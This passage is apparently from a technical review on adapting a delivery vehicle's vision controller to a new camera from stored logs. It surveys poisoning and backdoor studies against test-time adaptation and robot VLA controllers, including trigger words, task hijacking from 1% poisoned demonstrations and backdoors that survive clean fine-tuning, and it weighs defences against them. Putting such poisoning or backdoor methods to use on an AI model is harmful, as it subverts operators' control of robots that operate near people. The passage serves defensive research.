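Cong and colleagues poisoned the input streams of four live-adaptation methods with altered images, which they prepared without access to the target model. The most relevant method here is test-time training, which updates the encoder on a self-supervised task, here predicting how far an image has been rotated. Without adaptation, a ten-class object classifier scored 61.90% on heavily blurred images. With adaptation, it scored 30.87% after 50 poisoned images and no clean ones, and 26.97% after 100. Streams that mixed poisoned and clean images did less damage. When half of 100 images were poisoned, accuracy on clean images was 88.50%, compared with 93.43% for an unpoisoned stream. For Tent, a method that makes the model's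 predictions more confident, poisoning 20% of the stream lowered accuracy by 2.90 to 11.60 percentage points, depending on the test images.

An attacker can use unaltered images. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) repeatedly submitted ordinary images from one class that the model had already misclassified. They tested seven live-adaptation methods over 500 steps, with batches of 64 images and a different class in each of ten trials. Each range in the table below covers the average errors of the seven methods.

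| Test set | Error without adaptation (%) | Error with adaptation, no attack (%) | Error with adaptation, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.9 | 28.4–45.4 | 34.2–58.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 39.4 | 28.9–42.6 | 41.6–56.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 81.6 | 70.6–81.1 | 75.0–82.4 |

The attack increased error by 0 to 64% relative to each method's error without it. On CIFAR-100-C, all seven methods did worse under attack than the model that never adapted. The attack's images dominated the stream for a long period, so these figures don't measure the effect of a small share of such images.

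The mechanism matters even without an attacker. Many methods train on randomly altered copies of each image, and copies of misclassified images push the boundary between classes further in the wrong direction. In a simplified mathematical model, Hoang and colleagues found complete collapse only when the stream consisted of errors and the method also used such copies. A failing controller's log also contains a higher share of errors than usual, and offline training repeats them. The log is a much less selective sample than an attacker's, but the operator still has reason to limit how often the update reuses data from periods when the controller performed worst. *Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), by the same researchers, identifies gradual degradation on long, recurring streams as a separate danger.

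Some adaptation methods train on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, which gives an attacker another way in. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, added mislabelled images to the source data, equal in number to 10% of the target dataset. These are the accuracies in the target domain for a method that uses rotation prediction to bring two sets of digit images closer together:

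| Source → target | Clean data (%) | With mislabelled source images (%) | With mislabelled target images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 66.85 | 61.97 | 0.31 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 92.76 | 91.35 | 0.36 |
| MNIST → USPS | 88.69 | 85.74 | 7.76 |
| USPS → MNIST | 82.23 | 82.56 | 9.88 |

Accuracy could fall below the 10% expected from guessing because the wrong labels were consistent, with each digit labelled as the next one. Random labelling mistakes would probably do less harm. On photographs of office objects, where training started from a network pretrained on a large image collection, accuracy generally fell less, but still often by more than 20 points. A small set of wrong labels from the target domain did far more damage than the same number from the source domain, so an operator who adds a few hundred labelled new frames to the update should check those labels with particular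 care.

### Poisoned robot controllers

Recent experiments on controllers mostly concern backdoors, which leave behaviour normal until a particular word or object appears. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, fine-tuned a small VLA on 320 clean demonstrations of a real arm placing a toy brick, plus one or three poisoned ones. Every version of the model succeeded in near 50% of trials without the trigger word. When the word was present, the unpoisoned model succeeded in 27.8% of trials, so the unfamiliar word lowered success by itself. One poisoned demonstration reduced this rate to 6.7%, and three (about 1% of the data) reduced it to zero.

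*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder attack, which makes a simulated arm complete a different task, chosen by the attacker, whenever a certain object is in view. With 1% of demonstrations poisoned, the paper reports an average success rate of 78.2% across four VLAs, but its attacker also controls the training procedure. Two earlier attacks that mixed the same share of poison into ordinary training averaged only between 7.7% and 17.9%, depending on the model. The 78.2% figure is the relevant one for an operator who pays someone else to run the update.

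Both studies poisoned demonstrations, in which the attacker can specify the wrong action. An attacker can't do this directly with unlabelled video, but if the loss uses logged commands, altering those commands could affect the update. The model may also have contained a backdoor when the operator bought it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in the parts of a VLA that later fine-tuning barely changes, so that it remains after training on clean data.

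### Defences and their limits

**Provenance records.** For each session, the operator should record who drove, which camera and software version were in use, where the files went and who changed them. If the recorder computes a cryptographic signature for each file, later changes can be detected. Bühler and Schutera argue that open-source robotics should treat provenance as a central concern. They estimate that 1% of one community collection would be about 230 episodes, although they don't know whether the attack would work at that scale. A valid signature doesn't protect against a misleading object that was really beside the route, or against a dishonest attendant.

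**Outlier screening.** A script can flag frames with unusual features or an unusually high loss. In experiments by Cong and colleagues, poisoned images had losses of around 1.5 under test-time training, while benign images had losses close to zero. But harmless images with blur or fog also had higher losses than clean ones. A strict threshold would therefore discard many of the frames that show how the new domain differs, along with rare events that the operator worked to record. A person should look at flagged frames before anyone deletes them. Screening for altered pixels would miss the attack by Hoang and colleagues, which uses genuine images.

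Images need screening even if they are also processed. Cong and colleagues tried reducing colour depth, random resizing and JPEG compression, and the poison still worked. Training the original model on poisoned examples stopped the drop, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long. Probably only the developer of a controller could do this.

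**Held-out recordings.** The operator can keep several labelled sessions out of the update and compare the old and new versions on them. These sessions should come from different days and, if possible, from a different person and storage system, so that one intruder cannot alter both sets. This test can reveal broad damage, but a backdoored controller will pass it unless the trigger is present in the recordings. Even then, an open-loop test may miss the backdoor. With one poisoned demonstration, the smolVLA model's predictions on recorded data stayed about as accurate with the trigger word as without it, while the real arm failed in more than 90% of trials.

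**Updates from disjoint subsets.** The operator can divide the log into several parts, for example five, make a separate update from each, and run all five versions on the same held-out images. If four plan similar paths and one plans a very different path, the data used for that one should be inspected. Each session has to stay within one part so that a corrupted session affects only one version. Shuffling the frames before dividing them would spread the corrupted data across all five. As long as fewer than half of the versions are affected, the median of their planned positions stays within the range of the unaffected ones.

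None of the experiments above tested this comparison, and it has weaknesses. It takes five training runs, each on only two hours of driving, so the versions will differ somewhat even with clean data. A part recorded at night may stand out just because it was dark. If the same smear was on the lens in every session, the five versions will agree even though they are all wrong.

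## Retraining the encoder with auxiliary tasks and feature alignment

Once the operator has screened the log, the encoder can use it to learn an auxiliary task, which is a second task whose answers the log already contains, or to learn to produce features like those from the source domain. Both approaches can leave the action head unchanged. Image translation is a third approach. Some newer methods require pairs of matching images from the two domains.

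### Predicting the command between two images

An early method of adapting a controller through an auxiliary task is Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), which Hansen and colleagues published in 2020. PAD gives the controller an auxiliary head πₛ, with parameters θₛ, that reads the same features as the action head. In most of their experiments its task was inverse dynamics: from the features of two successive images, it predicts the command aₜ that the robot carried out between them. The loss is

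L(θₛ, θₑ) = ℓ(aₜ, πₛ(πₑ(oₜ), πₑ(oₜ₊₁)))

where ℓ is the mean squared error if the commands are continuous. Before deployment, the developer trains all the parts together to minimise

J(θₐ, θₑ) + λ L(θₛ, θₑ)

where λ sets the weight of the auxiliary task. After deployment the robot receives no rewards, so J drops out. The robot takes one gradient step on L at each time step, which changes the encoder and the auxiliary head but not the action head.

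Forward prediction, which means predicting the next features from the current features and the command, is a worse task because it has a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs zero for every image and the forward model always predicts zero, the loss is zero and the features are useless. An inverse model has no such solution, because with constant features it can do no better than predict the average command, which leaves a loss equal to the variance of the commands. This protection is weak if the commands hardly vary, as on a vehicle that drives straight at walking pace for most of ten hours, so the log should include plenty of turns, stops and changes of speed. Predicting the next image pixel by pixel would also rule out the trivial solution, but Hansen and colleagues considered that task too hard.

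The auxiliary head has to be trained jointly with the action head before the camera changes. Joint training produces features that serve both heads, so restoring the features that predict commands may also restore those that the action head needs. A head added later would start with random weights and at first send arbitrary gradients into the encoder. Even after training, it could favour features in a form that the action head has never received. PAD avoids this by continuing with an objective that the encoder was already trained on. An operator who bought a controller without an auxiliary head therefore cannot use PAD as designed.

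### Where PAD helped and where it did not

Hansen and colleagues tested PAD on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with ten training seeds each. When they changed the colours of the figure and its surroundings, adaptation improved the average return (total reward per episode) on all nine tasks, including from 406 to 468 on the walking task. Training on randomised colours gave an average return of 594 on the walking task but did worse than PAD on six of the nine. On the walking task, PAD's advantage over the same network without adaptation grew from 15% to 44% when episodes were ten times as long.

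They also trained controllers in simulation and ran them on a real Kinova arm, with 25 runs per condition. Adaptation raised the success rate at pushing a cube from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth, and from 72% to 84% under moving disco lights.

Across all experiments, PAD improved results in 31 of 36 environments. Three of the exceptions were tasks with a pole on a cart, where returns fell by less than 1%. In the fourth, the real arm already succeeded every time without adaptation. In the fifth, with a simulated arm on a displaced mount, the success rate fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one run in 50.

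The count of 31 looks less reassuring because the results depend on the choice of auxiliary task. In four environments where an agent navigates a maze, Hansen and colleagues used rotation prediction instead of inverse dynamics, and adaptation improved all four results. When they tried inverse dynamics there, adaptation made all four worse. With new lighting, for example, the average score fell from 239 to −460, while an agent that moved at random scored −900. Rotation prediction helped on only four of the nine control tasks with changed colours. Hansen and colleagues suggest that inverse dynamics suits motor control and rotation prediction suits tasks that require understanding a scene. The delivery vehicle's job involves both, so the operator cannot tell in advance which one would help.

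### PAD on a stored log

Each training example for PAD consists of two images and a command, so the loss can be computed the same way from logged data as from live data. However, a log does not include the new images the robot would collect as adaptation changes its behaviour.

For the delivery vehicle, inverse dynamics has the attraction that its loss depends on the camera's height. When the vehicle moves forward by a short distance s, a ground point v pixels below the horizon moves down the image by about

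Δv = v² s / (f h)

With the same lens, raising the camera from 60 to 90 cm reduces the ground's movement in the image to two thirds at the same pixel row. An auxiliary head trained with the old camera would therefore underestimate the speed, and the error would show up in L because the log contains the speed commands. Rotation prediction would not reveal this error.

The old controller computed each command from the first of the two images, so an auxiliary head may be able to predict the command from that image alone and ignore the movement between the two. Lowering the loss this way would train the encoder to reproduce the old driving, including its errors. Small random variations in the commands would make this shortcut less useful, as would recordings in which the attendant drives.

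The other problem is that the encoder may stop representing objects that don't affect the commands. Hansen and colleagues expected inverse dynamics to make a controller less sensitive to such objects, which helps when they are distractions. But a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may also have no effect on the commands in the log. The loss then doesn't penalise the encoder for losing information about pedestrians, even though the action head depends on that information.

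### Matching the distribution of features

Feature alignment doesn't require an auxiliary head in the original controller. In Invariance through Latent Alignment (ILA), Yoneda and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the robot in the source domain and store the features and commands.
2. They train a forward and an inverse dynamics model on these stored features, then freeze both models.
3. They record images and commands in the target domain.
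4. They train a discriminator D, a small network that learns to give source features higher scores than target features. In alternation, they train the encoder to reduce the difference in scores and to produce features that fit the frozen dynamics models.

Apart from a constant, the objective is

min over πₑ { max over D ( E[D(z_source)] − E[D(πₑ(o_target))] ) + L_dyn }

where E is an average over the recordings and L_dyn is the sum of the errors of the two dynamics models.

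Yoneda and colleagues compared ILA with PAD on nine simulated tasks. They kept each visual change fixed during adaptation, as it would be after a camera swap. The table gives average returns for controllers that averaged 835 in the unchanged environment.

| Change | No adaptation | PAD | ILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 213 | 279 | 425 |
| New colours | 230 | 271 | 402 |
| New camera pose | 319 | 326 | 412 |

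ILA did better in each case but recovered only about a fifth to a third of the lost return. PAD gained almost nothing from adapting to a new camera pose, so the height information in its loss may not help much in practice.

In a separate test with a different base controller, Yoneda and colleagues removed parts of ILA's objective. Without the dynamics models, ILA worked about as well as before. Without the discriminator, it did worse than no adaptation: the average return fell from 228 to 176 with new backgrounds and from 234 to 117 with new colours. They suspect that the gradients were misleading because the target features were too unlike those the dynamics models had learned from. An operator who imitates PAD by fitting an inverse model to the old camera's features after the controller has been trained may have the same problem, since this is close to using ILA without its discriminator.

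On a real UR-5 arm, a controller trained in simulation reached a marked spot on a table in 15% of 20 runs. It usually pushed the gripper to the edge of the table, wherever the target was. After ILA, it succeeded in about 90% of runs. This experiment is close to offline adaptation because Yoneda and colleagues recorded the arm's movements before updating the encoder on them.

ILA depends on the robot visiting similar states in both sets of recordings. If one set has many sharp turns and the other has few, the discriminator can tell them apart by the turns, and the encoder learns to remove a real difference from its features. Yoneda and colleagues used random commands in both domains, which worked surprisingly well on a table but would be unsafe on a pavement. The delivery vehicle's operator could instead drive the same routes with each camera. The operator also needs source features. The developer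 might supply these without releasing its images, or the operator can get them from the old camera.

It is also hard to know when to stop training. Performance did not improve steadily with more updates, and the operator can't see the decline in an unlabelled log. The operator therefore needs the labelled sessions held out earlier during training as well as after it.

### Aligning features state by state

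The vehicle may still misjudge distance even if the two feature distributions match perfectly. When the delivery vehicle stops 1.5 m from a kerb instead of 1 m, the kerb appears in the raised camera's image exactly where it did in the old camera's. If the rest of the drive is similar, the features from the two sets of recordings already match, so training against a discriminator does not correct the error.

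Liu and Cao avoid this by comparing features from the same state. Their discriminator Q receives the features z together with the vehicle's state x, and estimates the probability that the pair came from the source domain. A second estimate corrects for how often each set of recordings visits that state:

log [ Q(z, x) / (1 − Q(z, x)) · p_target(x) / p_source(x) ] ≈ log [ p_source(z | x) / p_target(z | x) ]

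The mismatch L in their bound is the average of the right-hand side over the source data. In the kerb example, the state would include the distance to the kerb, so Q would compare the new and old cameras' views from 1.5 m and detect the difference.

In their theory, if every state produces the same distribution of features in both domains and the vehicle responds identically to commands, a fixed action head chooses the same actions and the vehicle reaches the same next states. The target loss then equals the source loss. However, the general bound contains a term σ for the difference between the raw images, which does not shrink as the encoder improves. The bound therefore allows the target loss to exceed the source loss even when the features are perfectly aligned, although the exact result rules that out.

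Part of this looseness comes from the way they combine terms. An intermediate step of the proof gives

J_t ≤ J_s + α √( 2σ + (2γ / (1 − γ)) · L )

so with γ = 0.99 the published version multiplies σ by 198 where a factor of 2 would do. The tighter version has the same underlying weakness, though. If the old camera produces images that the new one could never produce, σ is infinite and the bound says nothing. Liu and Cao argue that normalising the data keeps σ small, but their calculation assumes that an image is a linear function of the vehicle's state plus Gaussian noise. Street scenes are not like that.

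The experiments are a better reason to take the method seriously. Besides the racing experiments, Liu and Cao trained 20 controllers in different source domains until each had almost no source loss. They report that the estimated mismatch correlated strongly with how badly a controller drove in the target domain. The estimate requires no labelled actions from that domain, so it could help an operator compare candidate updates.

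However, the correction for how often each state occurs becomes unreliable where the two sets of recordings hardly overlap. Liu and Cao also kept the vehicle's dynamics the same in both domains. Most importantly for an operator who wants a fixed action head, they updated the head as well as the encoder when they continued training on expert labels. Their head was a single layer on top of a large image encoder, so freezing it might reduce performance only slightly, but the racing results don't show whether it would.

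### Translating the images

A developer can also train a network to make images from one domain look like those from the other, rather than changing the features directly. Bewley, Rigley and colleagues did this at the driving company Wayve in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018). They had about 60,000 simulated images with steering labels and 58,000 real images without labels, and the simulated and real images were not paired.

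The system has an encoder and a decoder for each domain, with a shared set of features between them. Encoding a real image and decoding it with the simulator's decoder gives a simulated version of the scene. Discriminators train the system to make translated images resemble images from the other domain, and a cycle loss trains it to recover the original when an image is translated to the other domain and back. The controller steers from the shared features and was trained together with the translator, using the simulated labels.

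Bewley and colleagues tested the result and several alternatives on a 250 m private rural road at 10 km/h. Steering error in the table is the average difference from the recorded steering, on a scale where full lock is 1.

| Method | Open-loop steering error | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 0.019 | 23 m |
| Simulation-trained controller, unchanged | 0.265 | 9 m |
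| Same controller, real images translated to simulated ones | 0.261 | 10 m |
| New controller, trained on simulated images translated to real ones | 0.059 | 28 m |
| Feature alignment with a discriminator | 0.032 | 15 m |
| Translator and controller trained together | 0.081 | No intervention in 3 km |

The method in the third row is the closest to the delivery vehicle's case, because it puts a translator in front of an existing controller. It was hardly better than doing nothing. Feature alignment did worse than driving straight ahead, even though its steering error was lower than that of the system that drove 3 km. The intervention distances for the unsuccessful methods come from a single lap each, but the joint system did so much better that this doesn't matter much.

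Joint training seems to have mattered. When Bewley and colleagues stopped the steering loss from influencing the translator, the open-loop error rose about 1.5-fold. It tripled when they removed the cycle loss on the images. They also pushed the simulated car off course at random while its autopilot steered, which produced labelled examples of recovery that the real recordings lacked.

All of this training can take place on stored data, but it requires labelled source driving and produces a new controller rather than updating a purchased one. The result also depends on accurate translation. On urban streets in Cambridge, the car generally drove well only if the translator rendered the road and parked cars correctly. When the translator rendered a parked car as footpath, the safety driver had to intervene. A delivery vehicle that drives on footpaths would be especially exposed to that mistake.

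### Learning from matched pairs

Pairs of matching images remove much of the guesswork, because the encoder no longer has to infer which source feature belongs to which target image. *UniLatent* (2026) describes a way to make such pairs when a robot arm is replaced by a different model. A simulator renders both arms with their grippers in the same position, in the same scene and from the same camera. The encoder for the new arm stays frozen, and the encoder for the old arm learns to reproduce its features:

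L_pair = ‖ E_old(o_old) − E_new(o_new) ‖²

A new controller then trains on demonstrations from the old arm, passed through E_old, and runs on the new arm with E_new.

In simulation, with no demonstrations from the new arm, a controller using the aligned encoder averaged 76.0% success over three tasks and two new arms. Without alignment, the same kind of controller averaged about 12%. Using the same aligned encoder and a pretrained decoder to translate the demonstrations into images of the new arm gave 44.5%. The translated images contained errors around the gripper and the objects it handled, which were absent from the images the controller received in deployment.

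In one experiment, the robot stayed the same and only the camera moved. Success at closing a box fell from 97% to 62% from the new viewpoint, and training on pairs from both viewpoints raised it to 89%. When the pairs showed arbitrary gripper positions instead of ones likely to occur during manipulation, success fell from 93% to 60% on one new arm and from 81% to 32% on the other. On real hardware, *UniLatent* reports 27 successes in 30 runs after fine-tuning on ten labelled demonstrations per task, and it gives no real-world result without these demonstrations.

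In *BIFROST*, Deng and Hanna (2026) pair whole sequences so they can also handle a change in dynamics. They record the real robot, set a simulator to the same visible starting configuration, and replay the recorded commands in it. They then train an encoder, which reads the history of images and commands, to place two histories close together if the same actions would lead to similar rewards and later features. Finally, they freeze the encoder and train a new controller in the simulator.

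In a simulated maze seen from the robot's own camera, their method succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 34% for a method that adapts vision and dynamics separately and 3% with no adaptation. On a real arm pushing a block, the success rates were 50%, 42% and 18%. The 8-point lead over separate adaptation on the real arm could be chance, since there were only three training seeds.

Replaying commands works only while the two robots behave similarly. If the real gripper holds an object and the simulated one drops it, the sequences no longer match, but the loss still pulls their features together. Deng and Hanna call the resulting training signal harmful. Their encoder also learns from rewards measured on the real robot. Removing this reward learning lowered the average return only from 0.25 to 0.21, well within the variation between seeds, so an operator without real-robot rewards might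 lose little at this stage. Training the new controller would still require a reward in the simulator.

### What the operator would need

| Method | What can run on stored data | What it needs besides the unlabelled log |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | The encoder update, although the experiments ran it live | An auxiliary head trained with the original controller |
| ILA | The whole adaptation | Source features and commands from similar states |
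| State-by-state alignment | The comparison of features | The state for each image, and expert-labelled source driving |
| Joint image translation | All training | Labelled source driving |
| *UniLatent* | Encoder and controller training | Models of both robots for rendering pairs, and source demonstrations |
| Deng and Hanna | Encoder training | A simulator that can reproduce recorded situations, and rewards |

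The delivery vehicle's operator has an advantage over most of these researchers. Driving with both cameras mounted at their respective heights, as on the earlier comparison lap, produces a matched pair of real images at every moment. The operator can then freeze the old encoder, make a copy for the new camera, and train the copy to minimise

‖ πₑ′(o_new) − πₑ(o_old) ‖²

The action head stays unchanged. Both cameras record the same vehicle state, so nobody has to measure it. The old camera's features also reflect its height, so the new encoder learns to correct for the difference in height. *UniLatent* instead freezes the new encoder and retrains the controller, so its improvement from 62% to 89% is encouraging but doesn't show how well a fixed action head would do.

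A single lap would not be enough, given how much *UniLatent* depended on coverage. The operator should record with both cameras for many hours and include the staged rare events. The cameras also need synchronised clocks, since a vehicle at walking pace moves about 7 cm during an offset of 50 ms. Some differences will remain because the higher camera can see over a low wall that blocks the lower one, and training cannot match features for something that only one camera recorded.

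The squared error also weights every feature equally, but the action head may rely heavily on a few. A small average error can therefore still change the driving. The operator could also train on the difference between the paths that the action head plans from the two sets of features, in which case the old controller's output becomes the training target.

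## Using the model's own outputs as the training signal

The old controller can supply the training targets for laps recorded with both cameras. For the ten hours recorded with the new camera alone, the only plans available are those the controller computes from unfamiliar images, and some of them are wrong. Several methods train on such outputs, which can work if the controller is right more often than wrong and its errors vary from frame to frame.

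### Entropy minimisation

Suppose a controller assigns probabilities p₁ to p_k to k options, such as passing a bollard on the left or on the right. The entropy of this prediction is

H(p) = − Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The entropy H of a prediction over k options is zero when one option has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all options are equally likely. Entropy minimisation uses H as the self-supervised loss L, so each update makes predictions more confident. Tent, one of the methods in the poisoning experiments, uses this loss.

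Take a prediction of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. The network derives it from a difference between two scores, z = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. The entropy is 0.673, and its gradient is

dH/dz = −p(1 − p)z ≈ −0.097

where p is the probability of left. With a step size of 1 applied directly to z, the probability of left rises to 0.62, and after ten such steps it reaches 0.90. The correct side plays no part in this calculation. If left is correct, the loss against the correct answer (−ln of its probability) falls from 0.51 to 0.11. If right is correct, it rises from 0.92 to 2.30. The entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325 either way.

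Entropy minimisation can still correct errors, because the same weights produce the predictions for all frames. The gradient is four times as large at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.55. If the model still classifies most views of bollards correctly and fairly confidently in the new sensor's colours, and gets a few slightly wrong, training on the clear views can therefore correct the others. But the gradient shrinks again near certainty and is as small at 0.99 as at 0.55, so an isolated mistake made with high confidence will hardly change.

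The method also cannot remove an error that all frames share. A controller may underestimate the distance to every kerb with complete confidence. This is another reason to correct the input for the delivery vehicle's camera height before any such update.

### Pseudo-labels and teachers

With pseudo-labels, one copy of the model, the teacher, predicts the answers, and another copy, the student, trains on them. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, compare two versions. A hard pseudo-label keeps only the teacher's most probable option i, and a soft one keeps all the teacher's probabilities:

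L_hard = −ln p_student(i)

L_soft = −Σⱼ p_teacher(j) ln p_student(j)

In the bollard example, a hard label gives a gradient of −0.4, so a single step takes the prediction from 0.6 to 0.69. A soft label from an identical teacher gives no gradient, so the teacher and student have to differ in some way. For example, the teacher can receive the original frame and the student a blurred version.

A confidence threshold excludes frames on which the teacher's highest probability is too low. This removes some wrong labels, but the excluded frames are often those that differ most from the source domain. Rusak and colleagues tested thresholds on an image classifier with corrupted photographs. They scored errors on a scale where an older network, AlexNet, gets 100. Without adaptation, the classifier scored 69.5. Training on hard labels lowered this to 53.8 without a threshold, 51.9 with a threshold of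 0.5 and 52.4 with a threshold of 0.9.

A loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels did better. Rusak and colleagues replaced −ln p with (1 − p^q)/q, where q lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies the gradient of −ln p by p^q, so a label has less influence if the student assigns it a low probability. The new loss lowered the score to 49.7 without a threshold, and adding one did not improve it.

The teacher can stay fixed, or it can follow the student. A slowly averaged teacher does the latter gradually, with an update after each step:

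θ_teacher ← (1 − α) θ_teacher + α θ_student

With α = 0.001, the teacher takes about 700 steps to close half the gap to a student that has stopped changing. A brief run of bad frames therefore barely affects the labels, but a persistent error in the student will eventually reach the teacher. Rusak and colleagues include this rule in a mathematical model of self-training, but their classifier experiments compared other schedules, all with the robust loss. The score (lower is better) was 54.0 with a teacher that never changed, 49.7 with one replaced after each pass over the data, and 49.2 with one replaced after every step. The fixed teacher achieved about three quarters of the best improvement, with no risk of the labels getting worse during training.

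Training a model on its own outputs makes its confidence less informative. In the same experiments, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points, and to 18.7 on the most heavily corrupted images. If the delivery vehicle asks the attendant for help when its confidence is low, the operator would have to set that threshold again after the update.

Self-training can also fail when the model's initial accuracy is poor, though poor initial accuracy does not reliably predict failure. On infographics, self-training raised a large classifier's error from 77.9% to 94.3% but lowered a smaller classifier's error from 89.6% to 85.1%. Rusak and colleagues also found no improvement on two datasets that mixed several domains, so self-training may not help an operator whose log mixes noon, dusk and rain.

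### Applying these losses to controllers

Many controllers output one path or a set of motor commands, without the probabilities needed to compute entropy. A developer can instead apply the entropy loss to the parts of the model that detect objects, but *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* points out that lower entropy there does not directly measure the effect on planning.

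Pseudo-labels are easier to transfer, because a planned path can serve as a label. *SelfD* (2022) describes a driving policy that learns offline from labelled recordings, generates several plausible labels for unlabelled internet video, and then trains again, still offline, on the enlarged dataset. Its goal is a policy that works in many places, whereas the delivery vehicle's operator wants to adapt to one camera.

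### Centaur: entropy over driving directions

Some planners score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the best, which makes them resemble classifiers. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, adapt one called Hydra-MDP, which scores 8,192 paths. Ordinary entropy over all of them would be misleading, because neighbouring paths have nearly the same score. Forty similar ways of driving straight ahead would count as indecision. Their method instead proceeds as follows:

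1. It samples 100 candidate paths, favouring those with high average scores.
2. It picks five of these as reference paths: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. It assigns each candidate to the nearest reference path and adds up the predicted scores in each group.
4. It divides the five sums s_a by their total to get shares q_a = s_a / Σ s_b, and computes the cluster entropy H = −Σ q_a ln q_a.
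5. It averages the gradients of H from four earlier frames and takes one step, changing only the part of the network that scores paths.

Because the method adds scores rather than averaging them, a direction with many candidates still gets a larger share than one with few.

The test used 12,146 recorded frames from the NAVSIM driving benchmark. NAVSIM's score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress, multiplied by factors for avoiding at-fault collisions and staying in the drivable area.

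| Planner | Score (%) | Time to collision (%) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP, unchanged | 90.3 | 93.9 | 86.5 |
| Switching to a safe path when cluster entropy is high | 64.2 | not given | 8.2 |
| Update with entropy over the 100 candidates | 91.8 | 97.1 | 85.7 |
| Update with cluster entropy | 92.6 | 98.0 | 85.9 |
| Human driver | 94.8 | 100.0 | 87.5 |

Most of the gain came from minimising some form of entropy, and clustering by direction added 0.8 points. In a separate comparison with three training runs per method, clustering by direction reached 92.10 and clustering by predicted scores reached 91.87, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

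Sima and colleagues also selected 229 difficult frames in ten categories. They report that the overall score rose from 56.47 to 74.14, but the category scores, weighted by the number of frames, give 49.4 and 68.9. The improvement is large either way, but it probably overstates the method's benefit because they began the selection by sorting clips by an existing planner's performance. The score for roundabouts rose from 32.6 to 76.5, while the score for yielding, for example to pedestrians, fell from 71.6 to 59.3. These two categories have only seven and eleven frames, but a pavement vehicle must often yield to pedestrians.

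Confident errors remained a problem. In one published example, the update raised the scores of two better paths, but the original choice still scored higher. In another test, 62.8% of the planner's failures had a cluster entropy above half the maximum, and the other 37.2% were at or below that level.

The evidence is also limited to open-loop tests. The training and test frames come from the same body of recordings, so the experiment shows better handling of hard scenes but not recovery from a new camera. The paper's main text says the sampling in step 1 uses average scores from the test set, but its supplement says they come from the training set. If the main text is correct, information from the test answers influenced the result.

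For planners that output a single path, Sima and colleagues trained a version of TransFuser that also predicts its own uncertainty. An entropy update raised its score from 83.4 to 85.7. An operator could not add this uncertainty output to a purchased controller without labelled driving data. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and has the planner keep more candidate paths for closer examination when the entropy of their scores is high. This carries less risk than an update, but it too requires a planner that scores several paths.

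### RoCA: a separate teacher for a new city

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example of offline adaptation without labels. Its teacher is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an answer for a new case from its similarity to known cases and estimates how uncertain that answer is.

The developer first trains an ordinary driving model on labelled data from the source city. Its encoder summarises each scene as a list of numbers e, called a token. The developer then groups human-driven paths by type of manoeuvre and learns a reference token for each path. For a new scene, the Gaussian process selects a group with reference tokens B and paths W, and predicts

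p̂ = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ (W − w̄)

σ² = κ(e) − κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ κ(e, B)ᵀ + σ²_noise

where w̄ is the group's average path and κ measures the similarity of tokens. If e is unlike all the reference tokens, σ² is large. In the target city, the driving model trains on the predicted path as a pseudo-label, and the main term of the loss is

(1/σ²) · ℓ(p_model, p̂)

where ℓ is the difference between the two paths. Further terms cover the type of manoeuvre and the movement of other vehicles. Weighting by 1/σ² does gradually what a confidence threshold does abruptly. The Gaussian process stays fixed while the driving model makes ten passes over the target data, which took about five hours on two A100 GPUs.

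Yasarla and colleagues moved two driving models, VAD-T and SparseDrive-S, between Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. The table gives the average distance from the recorded path over three seconds, then the collision rate, both measured in open loop.

| Model and training | Boston → Singapore | Singapore → Boston |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-T, unchanged | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 1.157 m, 0.224% |
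| VAD-T, ordinary fine-tuning with labels | 1.193 m, 0.263% | 1.105 m, 0.190% |
| VAD-T, RoCA in the source city only | 1.178 m, 0.211% | 1.006 m, 0.198% |
| VAD-T, RoCA adaptation without labels | 1.025 m, 0.192% | 0.951 m, 0.172% |
| VAD-T, RoCA adaptation with labels | 0.946 m, 0.178% | 0.890 m, 0.169% |
| SparseDrive-S, unchanged | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 1.014 m, 0.241% |
| SparseDrive-S, ordinary fine-tuning with labels | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 0.671 m, 0.122% |
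| SparseDrive-S, RoCA in the source city only | 0.791 m, 0.154% | 0.886 m, 0.156% |
| SparseDrive-S, RoCA adaptation without labels | 0.711 m, 0.132% | 0.688 m, 0.115% |
| SparseDrive-S, RoCA adaptation with labels | 0.492 m, 0.096% | 0.511 m, 0.104% |

Yasarla and colleagues emphasise that unlabelled adaptation beats ordinary labelled fine-tuning in most cases. It wins on all four measures for VAD-T, but on only one of four for SparseDrive-S, the more accurate model. The comparison also favours the unlabelled version because it started from a model that the Gaussian process had already improved in the source city.

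The model with RoCA training in the source city is a fairer baseline. Relative to it, the unlabelled update achieved between 27% and 66% of the reduction in path error that the same method achieved with labels. This gain is useful when labels are unavailable, but it does not justify skipping label collection when they can be obtained. The collision rates are weaker evidence because the full validation set has about 6,000 samples, so a difference of 0.02 percentage points corresponds to roughly one sample.

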